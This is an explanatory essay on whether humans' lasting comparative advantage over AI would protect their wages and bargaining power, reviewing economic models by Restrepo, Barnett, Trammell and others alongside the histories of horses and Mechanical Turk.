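# Does a lasting human comparative advantage protect human bargaining power as AI advances?

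## The question and the terms it uses

Comparative advantage is the ability to produce something while giving up less of other things than another party would. Economists use the idea to explain why people could keep paid work even if artificial intelligence (AI) became better than them at every task. AI runs on a limited supply of chips and energy, so its owners would gain by putting it to its most valuable uses and leaving other work to people. Bargaining power is the ability to obtain better terms from another party, such as higher pay or a say in what a company or government does. A person can be worth hiring and still be unable to refuse bad terms, but discussions of AI and jobs often treat comparative advantage and bargaining power as the same thing.

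Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for very small tasks, is one example. Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera, who both worked for Amazon, described it in ACM Queue in 2006, when it was new. Amazon needed people for millions of small jobs that software could not do, or could do only at prohibitive cost, such as settling conflicts between product listings or telling whether the Japanese text on a scanned page ran vertically or horizontally. Yet the customer set the price of each task, from one cent upwards, and paid only after accepting the answer. A worker could skip any task, but this hardly affected the customer, because somebody else could take it. Barr and Cabrera also described checking quality by giving the same question to as many as five people and accepting the majority's answer, so the customer did not rely on any one worker even for a single question.

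### Advantage, job, wage and power

Absolute advantage means being able to produce more of something than another party with the same time or resources. A post on the economics website Econlib illustrates how this differs from comparative advantage with the example of a master weaver in nineteenth-century Lancashire. The master was better than the apprentice at everything but left the winding of bobbins to the apprentice, because winding took time away from the loom. The cloth the master would have lost is the opportunity cost of winding, meaning the value of the best alternative use of the time. The apprentice's hour had a lower opportunity cost, so the apprentice had a comparative advantage in winding. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024, reposted in 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith concludes that everyone always has a comparative advantage at something.

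A comparative advantage does not guarantee a job. Suppose a man is slower than his neighbours at every task in a bakery but comes closest to their speed at folding boxes, which is therefore his comparative advantage. If his folding brings in less than the bench space and the supervisor's time cost, no bakery will hire him. Noahpinion gives the example of horses, which kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after the motor vehicle arrived. Their numbers still collapsed, because city land and the time of the people who looked after them had become worth more in other uses.

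A job, in turn, may not pay a good wage, and many full-time kitchen porters in expensive cities do not earn one. About 90% of tasks on Mechanical Turk paid ten cents or less, according to *Human Computation* (2011), Quinn and Bederson's survey of such systems. Work that software cannot do can therefore still be very cheap, although the figure is a price per task and does not show what a fast worker could earn per hour.

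Workers can earn a good wage without having bargaining power. A junior analyst at a bank may earn several times the national average while two hundred qualified applicants want her job. If she asks to stop working on Sundays, the bank can replace her within weeks. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) describes the same condition for a whole society. He writes that a fully automated economy could share its output widely, even with people whose work it no longer needed. Those people would have little power to stop a later change that left them with little or nothing, since their incomes would depend on whoever controlled the technology.

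Writers who disagree about the future of work agree that a comparative advantage does not guarantee bargaining power or high wages. The Econlib post predicts that people will keep a valuable role but grants that comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides divide the gains from trade. A more pessimistic forum essay, *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages.

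### The protective argument in five steps

To get from comparative advantage to bargaining power, an argument has to pass through each of these claims:

1. People keep a comparative advantage at some kinds of work, however capable AI becomes.
2. There is therefore demand for their work.
3. That demand is strong enough for them to earn enough to live well.
4. Others therefore depend on them, and they can withhold something that matters.
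5. Companies, states and AI systems therefore have to take their interests into account.

Smith's essay is the best-known case for the claims about jobs and pay. He grants that AI may one day be better than people at every conceivable task. He concludes, more cautiously than is often assumed, that plentiful, well-paid work is possible but depends on a limit that applies to AI and not to people. Computing power could be such a limit, but energy could not, because people need it too and the owners of AI might outbid them for it in a free market. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects people to keep an advantage for a different reason, because he thinks people care about other people.

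The claims about power come from Brynjolfsson. When AI lets people do things they could not do before, he writes, "people remain indispensable for value creation and retain bargaining power", in politics as well as in the labour market. When AI copies what people already do, he argues, workers lose economic and political bargaining power. His reasoning draws on the theory of incomplete contracts, which shows how owning a key asset gives someone power in a business relationship. Someone who controls an asset that a company cannot do without can command more income and a voice in decisions. For most of history, much of the useful knowledge in an economy was an asset of this kind, because it was in people's heads and nobody could buy it outright. Once a company has turned that knowledge into software, the company can own it, sell it and concentrate it in a few hands.

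A worker can have a comparative advantage without being indispensable. Suppose a weaver's apprentice has a comparative advantage in winding bobbins. If the apprentice walked out, the master would wind the bobbins and produce somewhat less cloth. That loss is the most the apprentice could threaten, and it would be smaller still if a second apprentice were available. Leverage is the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to impose a loss on it. It therefore depends on how much the other side would lose and how easily it could find a replacement, and comparative advantage alone determines neither.

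Aydin Mohseni (2026) makes the opposing case in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. Other parties can stop needing people, and a bargain guarantees each side only what it would have without a deal. For people facing a far more capable AI, that fallback could be worse than the life they had before AI existed.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and coauthors apply a similar idea to states and cultures, which they think have served people partly because they relied on people's work. Mohseni assumes in his model that human leverage shrinks as AI grows more capable, so the model does not prove that the need for people will end. He accepts that AI could keep depending on people if new tasks for them kept appearing. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the factual question of whether, and for how long, anyone with power will need human work.

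### Compute, AGI and the labour share

Compute means the resources on which AI runs, such as chips, data centres and their energy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. Here it means AI that can do every economically valuable task people do, given enough compute. This follows the economist Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025). These tasks include physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, and work such as therapy, where Restrepo supposes that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. Restrepo compares AGI to a recipe and compute to the ingredient. A society with AGI might still need human workers because it might have too little compute to use AGI everywhere.

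An input is a complement to labour if more of it makes labour more valuable, and a substitute if it can replace labour. Brynjolfsson's example of a complement is the bulldozer, because an employer will pay far more for a worker who has one than for a worker with a shovel. The jet engine is a less obvious example. It let one pilot carry passengers much farther in an hour, so airlines could have managed with fewer pilots, but demand for flights grew so much that they employed more. Brynjolfsson credits such complements with much of the rise in median wages, which have grown more than tenfold since 1820, though he warns that newer technologies differ from those behind that growth. A machine can substitute for labour in one task and complement it in the job as a whole, as when software reads a scan and leaves the doctor more time for patients.

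The labour share is the fraction of national income that people receive for their work. *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports the lowest share since its series began in 1947. The series measures workers' compensation as a percentage of output. The share held roughly steady between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), a report on a speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve. The decline began well before today's AI, and Barr said that there had been relatively little displacement of workers so far. A falling share does not have to mean falling pay. In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, average wages end up higher than before AGI, while the labour share heads towards zero because the rest of the economy grows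 much faster.

### Human computation as a record

Forecasts about AGI are hard to test, but we can consult the smaller history of human computation, in which people carry out steps in a computing process that machines cannot yet do well. Quinn and Bederson trace the modern use of the term to a 2005 doctoral thesis by the computer scientist Luis von Ahn and draw two conditions from the literature. The problem must be a kind of computation, so that a computer might solve it some day, and the system must direct what the people do. Writing for Wikipedia fails the second condition because contributors choose their own topics. Labelling photographs for a program that requests the labels meets both. Participants may work for money, for fun or out of goodwill. When the computer scientist Jim Gray disappeared at sea in 2007, for example, thousands of volunteers searched more than 560,000 satellite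 images for his boat.

The designers of these systems gave tasks to people because machines could not do them. Each task therefore has a rough starting date, when somebody judged that software was not good enough and built a system around people instead. One can count the years from that date until software caught up. The organisers also depended on people, at least for a time, so the terms those people obtained are evidence on whether such dependence gives people leverage.

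A human-only niche is a task that an organiser gives to people because machines cannot do it at acceptable quality and cost. Its opening date is when someone first organised the task around people, its parity date is when a machine first matched them at it, and its displacement date is when most of the work passed to machines. The technical barrier lasted from opening to parity, and any years from parity to displacement are how long people kept the work after a machine could do it.

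AI can match people on a test without displacing them at work. Brynjolfsson noted in 2022 that AI might read mammograms better than a radiologist, but a standard catalogue of occupations listed twenty-six other tasks in the radiologist's job, such as comforting a worried patient. He and two colleagues had examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That finding describes an earlier generation of systems, but the distinction between matching people at a task and replacing them in a job still holds. Restrepo adds that even where a machine can do the work, displacement may be delayed because its owners have a better use for the compute. Machines can also take over much of a market before they match the people in it. Quinn and Bederson observe that customers turn to machine translation when speed and cost matter most and to professional translators when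 quality does.

The choice of niches can also mislead. Famous cases of machines catching up are all niches that closed, so their average lifespan overstates how fast human work in general passes to machines. Human computation is biased in the same direction, because the field includes only problems that a computer might eventually solve. Some of its systems also helped to close their own niches. In the abstract of a 2007 talk, again titled *Human Computation*, von Ahn proposed using people's answers as training data to teach computers the same talents. Work that doesn't produce such examples may take longer to pass to machines. A fair count therefore has to include niches that are still open, with each one's current age recorded as its minimum lifespan.

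## Comparative advantage: what it guarantees and what it does not

Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or make 50 repairs, while a person can write one report or make two repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two reports for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only half a report. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in repairs. If the person spends an hour making two repairs that the AI would otherwise have made, the AI saves 0.04 hours (2 ÷ 50), enough to write four reports. The person could have written one report in that hour, so the net gain is three reports.

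The same arithmetic caps the person's wage. Nobody who can rent the AI will pay a person more for an hour than it costs to have the AI make the same two repairs, which take it 0.04 hours, or about two and a half minutes. If an AI-hour costs $1,000, the person can earn at most $40 an hour. If it costs $10, the most is 40 cents. The person works equally fast and has the same comparative advantage in both cases.

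In general, let r be the price of an AI-hour, and let h and a be what the person and the AI can each produce in an hour at some task. The person's hourly wage is at most r × h/a for the task where h/a is largest. In the example, h/a is 0.01 for reports and 0.04 for repairs. Choosing repairs over reports quadruples the most the person can earn, but that maximum is still proportional to r. In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, wages end up at a cap of this kind.

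A wage of 40 cents an hour need not mean poverty. When an AI-hour costs $10, a report costs ten cents instead of ten dollars, so an hour's work still buys four reports. But some things do not get cheaper along with AI. Renting a room for $800 a month takes 20 hours of work at $40 an hour but 2,000 hours at 40 cents, and a month has only about 730 hours. Wages can be too low to live on even without AI. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, an introductory essay, points out that about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today, although they too have comparative advantages.

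The cap applies only to work that AI can do. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms will pay exactly one machine's rental price for a worker with the AI's capabilities, but they will pay more for someone who is worse at every productive task and much better at coordinating a team. One simulation includes a large group of skilled producers and a small group of good coordinators. As AI improves, the producers drop out of employment, while the coordinators keep their jobs and move into teams of AIs. Wages fall for both groups along the way.

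### Smith's case for scarce compute

In Noahpinion, Smith in effect argues for a high r. He supposes that a given amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value in a medical appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce $200 in the same appointment. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so the human doctor sees the patient.

This works as long as there is more $2,000 engineering work than the available compute can do. If chips become so plentiful that the next-best use of the same compute is worth only $100, the AI can deliver $1,000 of care at a cost of $100. To compete, a human doctor who delivers $200 of care can charge no more than $20.

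Smith replies that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more on whatever AI does best, so the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else keeps rising. If income per person reached $10 million a year, he thinks, rich people would not hesitate to pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. He is right that the opportunity cost stays above zero while compute is finite. But it rises only if demand for AI grows faster than supply, and comparative advantage does not guarantee that.

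So far, AI work of a given quality has become much cheaper. An Econlib post cites a 280-fold fall between 2022 and 2024 in the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The post argues that chips are nearing a physical limit, with room for a 140-fold improvement, because the gates on today's chips are about 48 nanometres apart and the smallest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometres. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and transistors cover an area, so shrinking them by that factor in both directions would fit about 20,000 times as many on a chip. Better software can also do the same work with fewer calculations.

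Smith's argument does not cover energy and other resources that both AI and people need, and he gives examples of markets that have sent such resources to distant buyers. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and growing cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. He doubts that energy will be the main limit on AI, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. If energy did become the main limit, he expects governments would step in. In his 2026 introduction to the essay, he recommends laws to keep data centres from taking too much land and energy.

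That recommendation is a problem for the wider argument that work protects human bargaining power. Good wages were supposed to give people power, but if good wages depend on laws that restrain the owners of AI, people need political power before they can get those wages.

### Tabarrok's case that labour will keep its value

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok relies more on history than on scarce compute. He argues that machines have taken over almost everything people did for a living in 1800, yet workers still receive 50 to 60% of income. Automation makes goods cheaper, which leaves buyers with money to spend on other things that people produce. It also makes investment more profitable, so firms buy more equipment and their remaining workers produce more. Some new machines replace only older equipment, as tractors replaced horse-drawn ploughs, and others create new kinds of work.

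Tabarrok attributes the recent fall in the labour share to statistics that miss benefits such as health insurance. This does not explain the record low that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for 2026, because the bureau's measure of compensation includes employers' contributions to benefits.

Tabarrok also looks for a precedent for competition with more capable minds. Low-skilled workers' incomes rose over the past three centuries, even as population growth and better transport exposed them to many millions of more skilled competitors. Tabarrok first credited comparative advantage, but in a follow-up he gave most of the credit to technology and capital, which had grown faster than the supply of workers. The precedent is therefore no longer evidence that comparative advantage keeps wages up.

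The follow-up also argues that AI will be an imperfect substitute for people, meaning that it won't replace the same number of workers in every occupation. If an AI can do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, a person who takes over some of the economics frees much of the AI for programming. The AI in the repair example is also an imperfect substitute, since it does the work of 100 people on reports and 25 on repairs, but the cap on the wage still applies.

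Tabarrok accepts that this kind of specialisation does not guarantee higher pay, because AI could make the things people produce so abundant that their prices fall faster than output per worker rises. He therefore also counts on people owning the AI and spending their gains on goods and services that other people provide. He would worry most about a world with fairly expensive robots of human-like intelligence but little other technological progress, because the robots would take many jobs without making society much richer.

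### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

In an early 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argued that AGI could push wages below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive. He assumes that AI can fill any job. Raising and training a human worker takes about twenty years, but a company can start another copy of an AI in minutes. Companies will keep adding AIs as long as a job pays more than it costs to run another one, so the workforce becomes enormous.

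Barnett puts this into a standard formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which output is A × K^α × L^(1−α). L is the number of workers, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is usually about one third. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is (1−α) × A × (K/L)^α. If AI multiplies the workforce by 100 and capital stays the same, each worker has a hundredth as much capital and the wage falls by 78%. This fall need not last, because abundant labour makes investment in new capital more profitable. Once capital has also grown 100-fold, the wage returns to its original level.

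However, the supply of land and some other natural resources does not grow. If land has a weight of one tenth in the formula, multiplying both workers and capital by 100 on the same land lowers the wage by 37%, and multiplying them by a million lowers it by 75%. Better technology raises A and could outweigh this for a long time, but Barnett replies that innovation must eventually reach a limit. Food and housing also need land, and the owners of AI can bid for the same land, so the formula allows the wage to fall below what a person needs to live.

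In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that wages will collapse while living standards soar, because people will live on investments and government payments. They compare humanity's future to that of Qatar's citizens, who make up about 6% of the country's workforce and receive generous benefits while migrants do most of the work. They calculate that if US output rose tenfold and tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible. Even on their optimistic view, people would live well without earning a good wage, so their prosperity would not show that anyone needed their work.

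### Replies to Barnett

Some critics asked why Barnett counts AI as labour rather than capital, since it is a kind of machine. In his formula, adding more machines raises wages, as it did throughout the industrial era. But unlike the power loom, the automatic telephone exchange did not need an operator. Counting AI as capital improves the outlook for wages only if AI works better with people than without them.

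In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell (2025) shows how much depends on such details. He considers an economy in which machines can produce everything at a lower cost than human labour today. In the formulas below, K stands for all machines, including AI, and A and B measure how productive machines and people are, respectively.

| Output | What the formula assumes | Wage as machines multiply |
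|---|---|---|
| (√(AK) + √(BL))² | Machines can do everything but still gain somewhat from human help | Rises |
| AK + BL | Machines replace people at the same rate everywhere | Stays at B |
| √(AK + BL) | Machines replace people at the same rate, and natural resources run short | Falls towards zero |

The labour share falls towards zero in all three cases, even where the wage rises. Barnett commented that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own. Trammell took no position on how likely those conditions were, but he noted that natural resources receive only a small share of income today, which suggests that land scarcity has little effect at present. It could have a large effect if the workforce grew a million-fold.

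In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) proved that better technology must raise the wage of at least one type of worker if markets are competitive, the interest rate is constant and returns to scale are constant (doubling every input doubles output). With a constant interest rate, investors add machines until each one earns only the standard return. The rest of the extra output goes to labour, the one input that nobody can produce more of. Caselli and Manning note an exception if robots need a rare mineral, whose owners could then collect the gains instead. Barnett's argument, which this older theorem seems to refute, applies the exception to the whole economy, with land in place of the mineral. The disagreement is therefore about whether people or natural resources will be the scarcer input, which the theorem cannot settle.

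Their proof also compares economies before and after a change and leaves out the years between, which can matter a great deal to the people living through them. In the main version of a model by Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017), automation lowers real wages before raising them, and the recovery can take generations.

Wages can also hold up for a long time and then drop suddenly. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines automate the simpler ones first. If task complexity has a limit, machines eventually do every task and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If it has no limit and enough very complex tasks remain, wages rise forever. Smith reads the collapse as large but partial, with people still earning something afterward. Trammell disputes the calculation of how low wages would fall, because it depends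 on an arbitrary choice about which part of the formula to hold constant.

### What happened to horses

In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief used the decline of the horse to illustrate what technology might do to workers. His forecast was wrong at first. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that US unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and seemed to be on a long upward trend, but has mostly stayed far below that level since. Forecasts that horses would become redundant had also been wrong for a long time. A horse towing a canal boat could move about 50 times as much as a horse pulling a cart. Canals did not make horses redundant, because cheaper transport led people to ship more goods. The railway cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from twenty-nine to one within about three years. But people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number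 of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The petrol engine was different because it could eventually do nearly all of a horse's work. The number of horses and mules on US farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 (Olmstead and Rhode, *Reshaping the Landscape*, 2001) and had fallen below 3.4 million by 1958 (Csorba, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, US Department of Agriculture, 1959). A 1915 tractor sales booklet had assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs, which proved largely correct. In 1956, about a third of farms still used horses or mules, mainly with light equipment such as planters and cultivators, but two thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten days.

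*Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains the decline with an example much like the one about repairs. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul five ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If the profit on that haulage is less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

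The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but this was not enough to stop tractors from replacing horses, which still needed stabling, care and about three acres of cropland each. Olmstead and Rhode also found that the prices of horses and feed responded to the spread of tractors. This helps explain why earlier studies found little difference in cost between horses and tractors, and why farmers used both for decades. A worker could likewise seem competitive with AI because their pay had already fallen.

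Unlike farmers, who decided how many horses to breed, employers do not decide how many people are born. A fall in demand for human work would therefore lower pay or raise unemployment rather than shrink the population.

Unlike horses, people own homes, land and shares. These assets protect their owners' income, but they do not directly raise what an employer will pay for an hour of work. They help wages to the extent that owners choose to buy things from other people. People can also vote. Voters can tax the owners of AI, and they can limit the land it uses or reserve certain jobs for people, either of which could raise wages directly. How well this works depends on whether governments keep listening to voters.

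The ability to retrain and use new tools affects wages most directly. Retraining lets people move to the work where AI's lead is smallest. People can also use better tools to reduce that lead, whereas a horse, as Tabarrok points out, could not drive a tractor. If a new tool let the person in the repair example make 20 repairs an hour without making the AI faster, the cap would rise from 0.04 to 0.4 AI-hours.

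Investors also have to find it worthwhile to build such tools rather than buy machines that work alone. In a comment under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, its author gives a simple model of that choice. On standard assumptions, wages hold steady only if technology that helps people improves at least a third as fast as technology that replaces them. If the first improved by 1.5% a year and the second by 10%, wages would fall by nearly 3% a year and halve in about 25 years. This could happen even with no shortage of land.

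### Who gets the gains from trade

The repair example sets an upper limit on the wage and suggests a lower one. A person working alone could write one report in an hour. If the person instead spends that hour making two repairs for the AI's owner, this frees enough AI time for four reports. Any payment worth between one and four reports leaves both sides better off. If an AI-hour costs $1,000, the person's hourly wage is between $10 and $40. If an AI-hour costs $10, the wage is between 10 and 40 cents.

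Comparative advantage implies three extra reports to share but does not determine who gets them. The wage will be close to four reports if many owners compete for a few people who can make repairs, and close to one if a single owner can choose among thousands. It could be even lower for people without their own tools or workspace, because they might be unable to produce even one report without the owner's permission.

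## What human work is worth when machines can do all of it

Workers' bargaining power depends partly on how much everyone else would lose if they stopped working. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo models an economy with AGI in which people still earn wages, but output would hardly fall if half of them stopped working.

### Compute that keeps growing

Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives and that compute, though finite at any moment, grows without limit. Smith's case for good wages instead relies on compute staying scarce.

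All the world's computers together could perform about 10^15 operations a second in 1980 and 10^18 in 2007. Restrepo puts the current figure at 10^21 and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10^54. Estimates for one human brain range from 10^16 to 10^18. By these estimates, today's computers match 1,000 to 100,000 of the world's eight billion brains. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would exceed that of all human brains combined in about 16 to 23 years. The comparison is rough, because an AI may need more or less computation than a brain does for the same task.

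### Why machines take over essential work

Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of this work or the value of one more unit of it does too. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods and defending a country. Other work is supplementary, meaning that output can grow without limit while both the amount of this work and the value of one more unit of it stay bounded. He suggests that hospitality, literature, customer support and the work of judges are supplementary, and suspects that academic economics is too.

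He concludes that machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have the comparative advantage. An invented economy of 100 people shows why. It needs both office work and building, and its output is the amount of office work raised to the power 0.4, multiplied by the amount of building raised to the power 0.6. Replacing one person takes 1 unit of compute in the office and 30 units on a building site, so people have a comparative advantage in building.

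While compute is scarce, machines do the office work and people build. As compute grows, machines do much more office work, but the amount 100 people can build is limited. Building is then in short supply, so an extra builder becomes more and more valuable. When compute reaches 2,000 units, a builder is worth as much as 30 units of compute, and from then on it makes sense to use machines to build too.

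| Compute | Output | Wage per person | Labour share | Output lost if half the people stop working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 0.51 | 100% | 50% |
| 200 | 132 | 0.79 | 60% | 34% |
| 2,000 | 331 | 1.99 | 60% | 30% |
| 27,000 | 1,989 | 1.99 | 10% | 5% |
| 297,000 | 19,887 | 1.99 | 1% | 0.5% |

This is consistent with the theory of comparative advantage, which Restrepo says requires only one side to specialise fully, although many people take it to mean that each side should stick to what it does relatively best. In the example, all 100 people specialise in building, while the machines do both kinds of work because there are so many of them. Similarly, an island of 100 shoemakers can sell all its shoes to a continent that keeps its own shoe factories open, and the price of shoes will depend on what they cost to make on the continent.

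### From multiplying to adding

Once machines build too, one person is worth exactly 30 units of compute. The 100 people therefore count as 3,000 units, which can simply be added to the machines. If all work is a bottleneck, the general formula is

output = A × (Q + C),

where Q is the supply of compute, C is the compute it would take to replace all human work, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. People and compute used to multiply each other's output, and now they only add to it.

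Wages have the same cap as in the repair example. A person who saves 30 units of compute earns what those units are worth, A × 30, however large the economy becomes. Labour's share of income is C / (Q + C), where C is the compute needed to replace all human work and Q is the supply of compute, so it falls towards zero as Q grows. If Q ever came near 10^54 operations a second, the share earned by eight billion people would be too small to measure.

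In an extended version of the model, AI also does scientific research. Better technology then raises A, so wages can keep growing. Output grows faster than wages because the supply of compute also grows. Suppose compute grows by 10% a year and new ideas are hard enough to find that technology improves by only 5%. Wages then grow by 5% a year and output by 15%, and the labour share still goes to zero.

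Some supplementary work may stay entirely human. Suppose that replacing a hotel receptionist would cost $30 an hour in compute, but so many people want the job that it pays $20. The hotel keeps its receptionists because they cost less, but would switch to machines if their pay rose above $30. Restrepo therefore expects supplementary work to offer stable jobs but not rising wages. He also raises the possibility that much of today's work is of this kind and that machines never take it over, because compute is more valuable when used on problems such as fusion energy and defence against asteroids.

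### What happens if people stop working

With 200 units of compute in the invented economy, output is compute to the power 0.4 times labour to the power 0.6. If half the people stop working, output falls by 34%, because 0.5 to the power 0.6 is about 0.66. With 297,000 units, people supply only 1% of the total, so if half of them stop, output falls by 0.5%. Wages are positive in both cases, and two and a half times as high in the second, even though output barely depends on the workers there.

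Who bears the loss also depends on the amount of compute. With 200 units, the owners of the machines lose 34% of their income when half the people stop working, and the wages of those still working rise by 32% because labour is scarcer. With 297,000 units, the 0.5% loss is exactly the wages of the people who stopped. The owners lose nothing, so a strike would put no pressure on them, and the remaining workers get no raise.

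Real strikes could hurt more than the formula implies for a while, because machines in the formula can switch jobs instantly. In an extension of *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh assume that equipment built for one task cannot move to another, so firms must invest in new equipment before they can replace people. A hospital with no robots could not replace its nurses within a week, even if suitable robots existed.

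Workers in supplementary jobs could also gain something by acting together. If every receptionist refused to work for less than $29 an hour, hotels would still find it cheaper to pay them than to buy the compute, but their wage could not rise above the $30 an hour that the compute costs.

Restrepo ends by arguing that the economy would collapse today if half the population stopped working, but "In the AGI world, we would not be missed."

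### Why total wages stay above their old level

Restrepo also proves a more hopeful result. The sum of all wages never falls below what it was before AGI. His proof imagines a zone without AI:

1. A representative 1% of workers moves to the zone and works exactly as people did before AGI. If doubling the workforce doubles output, the zone produces 1% of what the old economy did, which equals these workers' old wages.
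2. The rest of the economy loses what they were producing there. In a competitive market, this equals their current wages.
3. A competitive market already arranges work so that total output is as high as possible, so the move cannot raise it.
4. The loss is therefore at least as large as the gain, which means that current wages are at least as high as the old ones.

The proof works even if nobody builds the zone. It requires employers to compete, since an employer without competitors could pay people less than they contribute. It covers only the total, so some workers can lose while others gain more.

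The comparison is with an economy that has no compute, as in the first row of the table, where the wage is 0.51. In that example, people earn almost four times as much with AGI. But today's workers already use computers, and their wages could fall a long way before reaching the level that the proof guarantees.

The proof fails if the zone needs anything scarce besides labour. Its farmers would need land, and the owners of AI might want the same land for data centres and solar panels. If they could pay ten times the old rent, the zone would have to match it or do without. Barnett forecasts wages below subsistence because of this kind of shortage. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but thinks it is limited, because AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. Even so, a tenant's wage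 could fall while the landlord's rent went up.

### Smooth and jagged transitions

The table shows what Restrepo calls a compute-binding transition, in which engineers already know how to automate building and lack only the compute. The wage climbs to 1.99 and stays there. In his fuller version, each worker can do several tasks, and machines take over the ones that need the least compute first. Wages dip while workers move to the remaining tasks, but they never drop suddenly, and total wages rise throughout.

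Suppose instead that nobody knows how to automate building until compute has reached 64,000 units. By then builders are the scarcest resource in the economy, and their wage has climbed to 7.96. When a laboratory works out how to automate building, the wage immediately drops 75%, to 1.99, while output more than triples. In an algorithm-binding transition like this one, people earn a high premium as long as their work is essential and nobody can automate it. They lose that premium when their last task becomes automatable, because no work is left that machines can't do.

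Both transitions end at the same wage, but a builder who took out a mortgage based on an income of 7.96 could lose the house. Restrepo expects the real path could combine the two, with limited compute slowing automation at some points and missing know-how slowing it at others.

### If the hardest tasks never run out

Restrepo's results depend on AI being able to do every task at a finite cost. In Korinek and Suh's favourable case, some tasks are always too complex for machines, but wages keep rising only if automation is slow enough for investment to keep up. With their illustrative values, wages keep growing as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Below 9%, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Above 18%, wages fall to what a machine would earn for the same work.

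Wages can fall abruptly. In one of their examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour and the two depend heavily on each other. Wages grow strongly until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before the share reaches 91%. In another simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, and they start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough new capital to make labour scarce again.

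Korinek and Suh describe a collapse in wages and Restrepo proves there is a floor under them, but the two results largely agree. The collapse is a fall from the peak wages reach during partial automation. With a fixed amount of capital, full automation returns the wage to exactly what it was with no automation. Adding a scarce natural resource leads to worse outcomes for workers in both models. When Korinek and Suh give minerals a weight of one tenth in the formula, wages peak after about ten years and people lose their scarcity value after 25, even though there are always tasks that only people can do.

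History is a poor guide to whether the complexity of human work has a limit. New occupations have kept appearing, but Korinek and Suh argue that these mostly recombine old mental skills. Writing instructions for a chatbot is a new job, yet it consists of deciding what one wants, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine that had mastered those skills could do the job as soon as it appeared.

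Nottingham's blog post *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* relays a further objection from Trammell that high wages for the remaining tasks give companies a strong incentive to automate those tasks next. This is a serious problem for the favourable case, because Korinek and Suh take the speed of automation as given. If high wages speed it up, automation could outpace investment even though the supply of hard tasks is endless.

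Governments could slow automation. Korinek and Suh discuss reserving "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, for people. They calculate that a government trying to maximise wage growth could keep wages rising even after full automation became possible. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all of what it could have produced.

### If machines never master an essential physical task

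Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gets a different result by assuming that no amount of compute can replace people in some essential physical task. Moravec's paradox is that walking across a room is often harder for machines than doing mathematics. If output is thinking work to the power 0.5 times physical work to the power 0.5, and only people can do the physical work, the labour share settles at 50% however much compute there is.

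People in this economy keep substantial bargaining power because output would fall by 29% if half of them stopped working and to zero if all of them did. Checking what AI produces could be a similar bottleneck if machines could not do it reliably.

Restrepo's model already lets the compute needed for automation vary between tasks, which Bara presents as the contribution. Bara's model differs by making one of those amounts infinite. In Bara's numerical example, where both amounts are finite, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of thinking, and compute grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over the thinking after about 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92 years. The labour share then goes from 50% to zero.

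Hard robotics problems can therefore delay Restrepo's result for decades, but not overturn it. Bara's evidence is that robots currently need 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second for tasks such as handling objects, which is a large but finite amount of computation. Human brains also manage these tasks with limited resources. An infinite cost would more likely come from a law that reserves the work for people, or from customers who refuse to accept a machine.

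### Rising wages with a falling labour share

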